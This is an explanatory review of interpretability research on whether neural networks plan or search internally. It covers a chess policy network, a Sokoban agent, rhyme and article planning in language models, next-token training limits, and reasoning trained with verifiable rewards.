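Knowing the next few moves isn't enough by itself to show that a network is searching. A strong chess player who has seen a mating pattern a hundred times knows the next three moves at a glance, without weighing alternatives, and a network could do the same. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, whereas a search has to weigh several complete or partial plans against each other. A claim that a network "plans" or "looks ahead" is therefore often weaker than a claim that it searches.

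### The third move of a line

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network by itself, with one forward pass per position. The network treats each square as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for a given square at a given layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move on the square where the piece lands.

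"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on positions chosen so that rules of thumb would fail. The selection started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. A puzzle was kept only if a tiny version of Leela gave a probability of at most 10% to each move the solver had to find, while the full network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and on the third move, counting both sides, a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

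For the main experiment they altered each board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the tiny network's opinion of it barely changed. They ran the full network on both boards and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original one. If this changes the output, that square held information the network needed. At layer 10, copying the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. A move that started at 50% would fall to

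1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

The altered square and the first move's landing square naturally matter too. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information between squares. Jenner and colleagues also found one that often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

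Other heads link a square to the squares a particular piece could reach from it. In the example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of h4, so the network could still represent the rook's arrival there but not what it would attack. Similar interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the study's closest evidence of evaluation, because the consequences of the third move affect the choice of the first.

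A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. So in these puzzles the network represents a later move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test whether the network compares lines. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and the effects were weaker where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. It is unclear how much the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

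### Longer lines and second branches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than with a random network. The attention head from the earlier study also carried information back from the fifth move, but only in some puzzles. It responded most strongly when two moves in a row landed on the same square and the next landed on a different one, wherever in the line this happened.

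A general look-ahead procedure would use one mechanism at several depths, but so could a network that had learned a common tactical pattern. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Disturbing the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network favour the other line, so its choice depends on later moves in both lines. The network could do this without comparing the lines internally. Its last step turns scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. If two moves have equal scores and one score falls by 1, the other move rises from 50% to 73%.

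Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, provide evidence for this simpler account. They approximated the layers of a newer Leela network with features that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or a square that a rook defends. For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, 7.05% of the distinct features across the two lists appeared in both, equivalent to about 13 shared features. Where the network clearly preferred one move, the average was 1.63%, or about three features. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and features for the rival move by 1.8%.

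The network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel. A tree search also evaluates branches separately, but it then has to combine the results, for instance by assuming that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply. Neither study shows a step like that. The network's design also partly explains why it treats moves separately, since it calculates each move's score only from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

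### Missing a mate in one

Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and just ahead of another queen capture at 26.1%. They traced the mating move's low probability to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing that pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

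A search only one move deep would not miss this mate, because it would examine the board after every legal move, including the one that ends the game. Such misses were rare in the tests by Miłosz and colleagues, but even one shows that the network has no routine that reliably checks the result of every move.

The network can also rank the right move first in a middle layer but choose a different move in its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by working out which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped after each layer. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

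The chess network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles, where it found the right move in an earlier layer but did not choose it in the end. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention connection still weakened the network's preference for the right move. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

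On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training data put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so the training target does not explain the network's mistakes. The network's value output also rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of cases, so a program that ran the network on both positions and took the better one would nearly always have been right. Within a single pass, though, look-ahead is one influence on the choice, and a general preference for safe moves can outweigh it.

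### A network that learned to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a planner, a model of what its actions do, or example solutions.

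The network has three main layers and runs through them three times before each step, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its activations from one step to the next, so it can continue a calculation over many steps, whereas Leela's policy network starts over at every position.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. When these predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

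The researchers then showed that the agent acts on these plans by altering them. In 200 specially made levels, the agent could push the last box to its target by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the first push as going the long way. The agent then took the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes of similar size. Similar changes to the agent's own planned walking route worked 90% to 99% of the time.

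The evidence that the agent evaluates and revises its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples. In one level, the plan decoded by the probe first follows a direct route that turns out to be impossible, then changes to a longer one. In another, the agent changes which target it plans to push a box to. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evaluation, but a network that gradually improved a rough guess, without scoring either version, might produce the same probe results.

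### How the routes grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The network stores its activations in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number roughly means that a box or the agent on that square will move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

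The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. On each run through the layers, it extends the marks to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It extends them more strongly in a straight line than round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase its last squares, so that a different route can grow.
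4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both routes appeared at first, but one gained a slight lead that grew until the other vanished. When the researchers removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

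This is much better evidence of search than the chess studies. The network generates alternatives, chooses between them and backtracks from dead ends, and the researchers identified the weights responsible for each step. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained separately.

The network does not seem to evaluate routes as a textbook agent would. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a 12-step route should score 0.4 less than an 8-step one, but the numbers in the channels don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

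Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned search system that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, and that its channels act as a learned value function. Targets add positive numbers to the channels, obstacles add negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger direction. This is a reasonable case for a learned objective, but the objective is narrow. It amounts to "get this box to a target", expressed through how routes spread, with no general score for comparing outcomes.

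In 2024, an overlapping team had concluded with low confidence that the same network does not search, because they could not find a representation of each plan's value. The later paper found competition between directions on individual squares, which a probe for one value per plan could easily miss. Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends mostly on how strictly one defines evaluation.

### Why time to think helps

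Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the share of levels the network solves rises by 4.7% when a program shows it the opening position for six extra steps and ignores the moves it picks. The six steps add 54 layers of computation. The network extends its planned routes only a few squares at a time, so its first plan is often incomplete. If it acts on that plan, it may push the nearest box onto a target in a way that traps the others. In levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it would otherwise have placed its first box about four steps too early.

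The agent also learned to take extra steps that give it more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step lowers its score. The plan changes faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the agent six extra steps of computation removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers made the agent stand still instead of circling, it then followed the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

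A stored table of moves would give the same answer however many times it was shown the same board, so the network must work out part of its solution while it plays. That doesn't prove that it searches, because any process that gradually improves a guess would benefit from more time. The effect of extra time also differs from what a standard search would show, since the number of extra steps a level required did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to expand, and more than 16 extra steps made the results slightly worse.

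### Two kinds of training

By the four criteria, the Sokoban network does a simple form of search, while the evidence on Leela's network supports look-ahead but does not clearly support search.

| | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents later moves | Yes in hard puzzles, weakly by the seventh move | Yes, box moves up to about 50 steps ahead |
| Evaluates them | Consequences of the third move affect the first | Detects blocked routes; no known score for a whole route |
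| Compares lines | Scores first moves in parallel; no clear comparison of replies | Directions compete on each square |
| Revises | Preferred move changes between layers, sometimes for the worse | Erases dead ends and grows other routes |
| Learned from | The results of a tree search | Rewards |

Leela's network plays well, but researchers have so far found something less in it than the internal tree search that Hubinger and colleagues thought such a network would plausibly need.

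The difference may be partly due to what each network had to learn. Leela's network was trained to imitate an earlier version's tree search, so it could do well by recognising moves that a search would favour. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards and had to find its own solutions. Its design also helped, because it repeatedly updates a grid of activations, which suits building a route square by square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a more ordinary design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

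A base language model learns mostly from text produced without a search algorithm scoring the alternatives, and it receives no reward when a plan works. Neither game-playing network is therefore evidence of what prediction alone produces.

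## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

People who write rhyming couplets often pick the second rhyme early, because the rest of the line has to lead up to it. A language model could instead write the second line one token at a time and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied which words the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents before it writes them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers approximated the model's layers with recognisable features, as Lin and colleagues later did for a chess network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

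Changing those features changed the wording of the line as well as its rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which dropped both the rabbit and the comparison. When they added a feature for "green", the model could end its line in "green" even where that didn't rhyme. In 25 sampled poems, it ended on the injected word 70% of the time.

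However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had not planned a word or the approximation missed the features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the model is proprietary. They and most later researchers have used open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

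### Why a readable word is not yet a plan

Earlier studies had trained probes to predict later words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful prediction doesn't demonstrate planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the numbers several places ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

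Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what an internal representation of a later word causes. It has to meet both of these conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" might already be active at "Texas", and removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" would not have influenced the word before it.

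The "rabbit" features meet both conditions, since suppressing them also removed the words "like a starving". Backward planning is the part that resembles goal-directed behaviour, because the intended ending changes the steps that lead to it.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A minimal test of backward planning requires a model to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave models incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "accountant", but the model must first write the article "an", which is correct only because of the noun that follows.

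They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When "a" was correct, all five wrote it more than 80% of the time. When "an" was correct, only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest models always wrote "a".

A parallel task about counting makes it unlikely that the smaller models had failed to work out the noun. After a prompt in which four of five dogs left, smaller models could produce "there are 1 dog". The number is right, but it had no effect on the verb.

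In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected its use of "a", the more common article and so the default. The researchers also took sentences where the models had wrongly written "a" and multiplied the planning features by five. This greatly improved the results, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Those models therefore have part of the mechanism, but when they fail, too few of the features are active.

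Some explanations don't involve planning. The "accountant" feature might directly raise the probability of "an" because the network stores the two in similar ways. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so most of the effect must pass through other features. Another possibility is that the network treats "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of mechanism appeared.

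### Rhymes in open models

Choosing an article requires looking only one token ahead, whereas a rhyme may be eight tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features affect a word several tokens later.

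A test for backward planning compared the second line written under this steering with the one the model had originally written. The last word of each line was removed, and the steered model filled it in. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it produced the rhyme no more often. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that suited the new ending.

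The Qwen-3 models mostly seem to start the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the coming line break make the network attend back to the first line and pick up the rhyming sound. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models have features for a specific word just before they write a short phrase that ends in that word, such as "night" before "in the night". This could be planning over a few tokens.

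Maar and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, describing implicit planning as universal and present even in the smallest models. One of their tests removes the first line of a couplet and the final word of the second, then has the model fill in that word. All the models restored a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line contained clues to the rhyme. Those clues could be there without planning, because a first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds likely, and such a line could well end in "sing" anyway.

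Their steering experiments avoid this problem because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. The researchers subtracted the average activations for lines with one rhyme from those for lines with another, and added the difference at a single token. After a first line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where the earlier words lead quite naturally to "light".

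The disagreement over small models may come partly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place while the model chose its final word, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which can reveal such a contribution, though this method can't always distinguish it from the effect of a shared topic.

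The location of the steering also matters. Maar and colleagues could consistently change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line. But early in the network, the activations at that position mostly represent the word itself, so changing them may amount to giving the model a different first line. A model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would then respond the same way as one that planned ahead.

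### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the last word of a line with the line break after it in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, and most clearly in the larger models, probes at the line break could read information about the rhyme about eight tokens before it appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

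The researchers then ran each model on two first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced every layer's activations at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
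| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses the information about the rhyme at the line break. The other models continue to rely on the rhyming word itself, even though a probe can also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. The line break may contain that information only because the network attends to the word before it. This possibility shows why Hanna and Ameisen ask for more evidence than decoding.

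When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. The effect at the line break peaked at 63%, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. The interval is wide because the estimate comes from five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering check with far more data found the same shift and a stronger effect of 85 to 95%.

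Five attention heads produce most of the effect of replacing a whole layer. Replacing a single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the three that attended most to the rhyming word had almost none. In a stricter version of the test, which followed information from the last word through all five heads, the model wrote the other rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the whole-layer effect. Random sets of heads had no effect.

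Size alone doesn't explain the result, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment supports forward planning but doesn't show whether the model chooses the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. They also concede that the information at the line break might affect the output only when researchers insert it artificially.

### Planning and improvisation in code

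Program code also contains tokens that make sense only because of what comes later. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a partly automated way to tell whether a model plans or improvises when it writes such tokens. They look for a feature that promotes a later token, then suppress that feature. They call it planning if this changes the next token and some of the words in between, and the later token disappears. They call it improvisation if the feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it.

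By this test, Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" had no influence until the last word. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion (from "had to grab") then combined to produce that word. So two models can write acceptable lines to the same prompt even if only one plans ahead.

The researchers then studied 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classified the model's behaviour as planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing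 the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the task.

Another case is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But the instruction appears to be to find the nth tetrahedral number, so the model had not yet processed which number to compute when it reached "find". A feature at that word cannot contain a plan for this formula, even if suppressing the feature disrupts the answer.

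The base version of Gemma-2-2B is better evidence of what prediction training alone can produce. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks and 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The tuned model solved all of them, but only because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve. The base model also had planning features in many of the tasks it failed. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it produced the right formula. Tuning therefore seems to have improved how the model chooses between plans that prediction training had already made possible.

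None of the language-model experiments shows a model estimating how well a line would turn out with each ending, or abandoning an ending because the line could not reach it. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could follow the competition between routes and watch dead ends disappear. Having features for two possible continuations, or having "rabbit" and "habit" active together, looks a little like search, but learned associations between a context and a likely ending, and between that ending and the words that usually precede it, would be enough to produce everything described so far.

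### Does training on correct text discourage planning?

During training, a language model predicts each token from the text that actually preceded it, even if its own predictions for that text were wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to plan. They describe tasks where the model never learns the right prediction. LeCun makes a different argument, that errors build up as a model writes. On his account, the model may have learned to predict well and still make these errors, in which case a program that checks the output and backtracks could help.

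Their example is a graph in which several arms leave one starting point. Here is a small version with two arms:

```
S → A → B → C
S → D → E → F
```

The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start S and a goal, say F. The correct answer is S, D, E, F. Given the correct beginning "S, D", the network can predict E by finding the connection that starts at D, and then predict F in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

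The cheat doesn't work for D, since two connections leave S. To predict D, the network has to trace the path back from F. But once it predicts the later steps easily, they no longer provide a training signal for learning to trace the path, and the only feedback left is whether the first step was right. Suppose tracing the path takes five operations and the network could learn any of 10 candidates for each. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and the network receives no credit for getting four of the five operations right.

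Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on up to 200,000 such graphs. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm no more often than chance, which is half the time with two arms. When the researchers started a network on a wrong arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, as expected if it had learned the cheat. Networks that learned to write the path backwards from the goal succeeded, because every step was then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct answer from the input, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the graph, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

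They suspect, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with stories. An author may need to think of a backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve. A model trained on the finished text can learn to predict the resolution from what precedes it, so it might never learn to prepare for one.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduces the failure but disputes part of the explanation. A network trained to predict only the first step, without the easy steps, also failed. The easy steps therefore do no direct harm, and the open question is why the goal alone provides too little to learn from.

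Success depends partly on how the prompt presents the graph. Still using teacher forcing, Frydenlund kept each arm's connections together and in order, and put the question before the graph. Every training run then succeeded with up to five arms. With the question after the graph, only one run in 11 succeeded with five arms. These networks process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they have to represent the graph before they reach the goal. Keeping each arm together also makes the task much easier, though, and moving the question did not help when the connections were shuffled.

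*The Factorization Curse* (2024) attributes the problem to the training objective's left-to-right order of prediction. It proposes training that doesn't depend on one fixed order, so that a network learns to use context from both directions in a sequence.

These experiments show that next-token training can fail on a task that needs lookahead, but it doesn't always discourage planning. Suppose that "an" is the correct article 10% of the time. A model that ignores the coming noun can do no better than give "an" a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of

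−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

A model that predicted every noun perfectly would have no loss on the choice between "a" and "an", so training favours looking ahead. In a couplet, the rhyme has much less influence on the next word, so planning for it lowers the loss by less. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's results, and they suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, in the cases where planning lowers the loss most. They add that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, since a model that fails to predict "an" during training receives it as input anyway. Training on a model's own output, for example with rewards, would make it continue from its mistakes.

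### Events later in a story

The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable than the open models in these experiments, and the trend with size in the a/an test makes it risky to assume that they plan as little. Recent work has tested somewhat larger models on longer texts. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each one as a change in a character's state of mind, in relations between characters, or in the world around them.

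At the end of an event, probes of the models' activations could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurs. A reader could also make such predictions from the story alone, since a quarrel makes a reconciliation more likely. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the text so far. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a better text predictor might reduce that advantage.

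The remaining advantage might not come from planning either. The information a model computes to predict the current token may also happen to be useful for later ones, which researchers call breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, where the model does extra computation now because the result will be useful for later tokens. A probe can succeed in both cases, so its success doesn't distinguish between them.

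Jung and colleagues also tried steering. In OLMo-3.1-32B, pushing the activations along the direction their probe used to predict a change in relations between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma-4-31B, where probes predicted these events about as well, pushing in either direction lowered the share at higher strengths, and the text often broke down. Even the OLMo result is weak evidence of a stored plan, because the researchers applied the push at every token from the start of the story. That can make a model write more about relationships throughout, whether or not it had represented any particular event in advance.

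## What do written reasoning and training on rewards add?

A model that chooses its rhyme at the line break has to do so within a single forward pass, whereas one that reasons in writing can write down part of a plan, read it back and change it. Developers now train models to reason this way by rewarding correct final answers. Search can then happen in the text, and the reward gives the training an explicit objective.

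### More steps than layers

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer below, so a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in a row before it outputs a token. Some problems need more steps. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating. Starting from 2 and dividing by 11 gives 4, 5, 3, 9, 4 and so on, and each result depends on the one before. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a general shortcut.

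Writing out intermediate results lets the network do more steps in a row than a single pass allows. Once it has written "5", that token enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and the network can start on the next squaring. With 60 layers per pass, a thousand tokens allow up to 60,000 layers of computation in a row. The top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, so the text serves as working memory.

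*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that suit circuits of fixed depth. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, roughly by writing the output of one gate per token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. Logarithmic growth (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens) adds little, while growth in proportion to the length adds more. These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, which training may not find.

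### A search in text

Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 9, using each once. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. Propose: 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves 2, 3 and 14.
2. Continue: 14 + 3 × 2 = 20.
3. Check: 20 is not 24, so reject this line.
4. Back up: return to 2, 3, 5 and 9.
5. Propose again: 9 − 5 = 4, and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

The prompt supplies the goal here, and the text records what the model has tried, without a separate program storing a search tree. There are six pairs of numbers and four operations, so there are 24 possible first steps and about 1,150 complete sequences. A conventional program could check them all instantly, but a model must generate tokens for each sequence it tries, so it needs some sense of which are promising. It may also get the arithmetic wrong or try the same sequence twice. A model could also write a passage like this after finding the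 answer inside a forward pass, in which case the written search would have played no part in finding it.

### Learning from searches that fail

Most text contains finished solutions with the failed attempts removed. To test whether this matters, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used a version of the puzzle with four input numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They used 12 simple search strategies to generate written attempts at 500,000 puzzles, including dead ends. Only 57% of the attempts reached the target. They then trained two 250-million-parameter models of the same design from scratch, one to predict this text and the other to predict only correct, direct solutions.

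On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of puzzles, although it had seen far fewer correct solutions than the other model, which solved 25.73%. The comparison is a little uneven because a model that backtracks gets several tries within one answer, but those extra tries are also the advantage of learning to backtrack. Backtracking partly addresses LeCun's argument about accumulating errors.

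The search programs did slightly better on average than the model that learned from them. Their task was easier, though, because ordinary code did the arithmetic and kept track of the remaining numbers. The model did both itself and made about two arithmetic errors per search. Its searches did not closely follow any single strategy from the data.

Unlike Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which learned the results of a search, this model learned from prediction alone to carry one out. But the search programs that generated this model's training data had an explicit goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to search from ordinary text.

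Gandhi and colleagues then used rewards to train the model further, in two ways. In the first, they retrained it on its own successful searches on the training puzzles, and three rounds raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the second, they rewarded correct and short searches, which raised accuracy by about 6 points. The improved models solved roughly 36% of the puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve when producing the data, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

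### Rewarding checked answers

Written searches are scarce outside puzzles like these. Reinforcement learning can do without them if a program is able to check the final answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely used method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. Sample: the model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
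2. Score: a program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare: the program works out how far each reward lies from the group's average, as A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Update: training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive A, and lowers it for those with a negative A.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal. DeepSeek also limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

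The checker scores only the final answer. If a response reaches the correct answer after a wrong turn and a recovery, the update makes both more likely, along with everything else in the response. Across many questions, habits that tend to lead to correct answers should become more common. The objective is explicit during training, but the finished model runs without the checker or the known answers, and a program samples its tokens as before.

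### What DeepSeek gained and what it gave up

DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. Apart from correct answers, it rewarded only the use of a set format that separated the reasoning from the answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it more often checked its work and tried alternatives. (R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added training on thousands of readable examples.)

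A base model from late 2024 could have learned these habits from text written by earlier reasoning models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the same competition, while the instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. So copying from reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. The starting model also matters a great deal. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve and began repeating themselves as their answers got longer.

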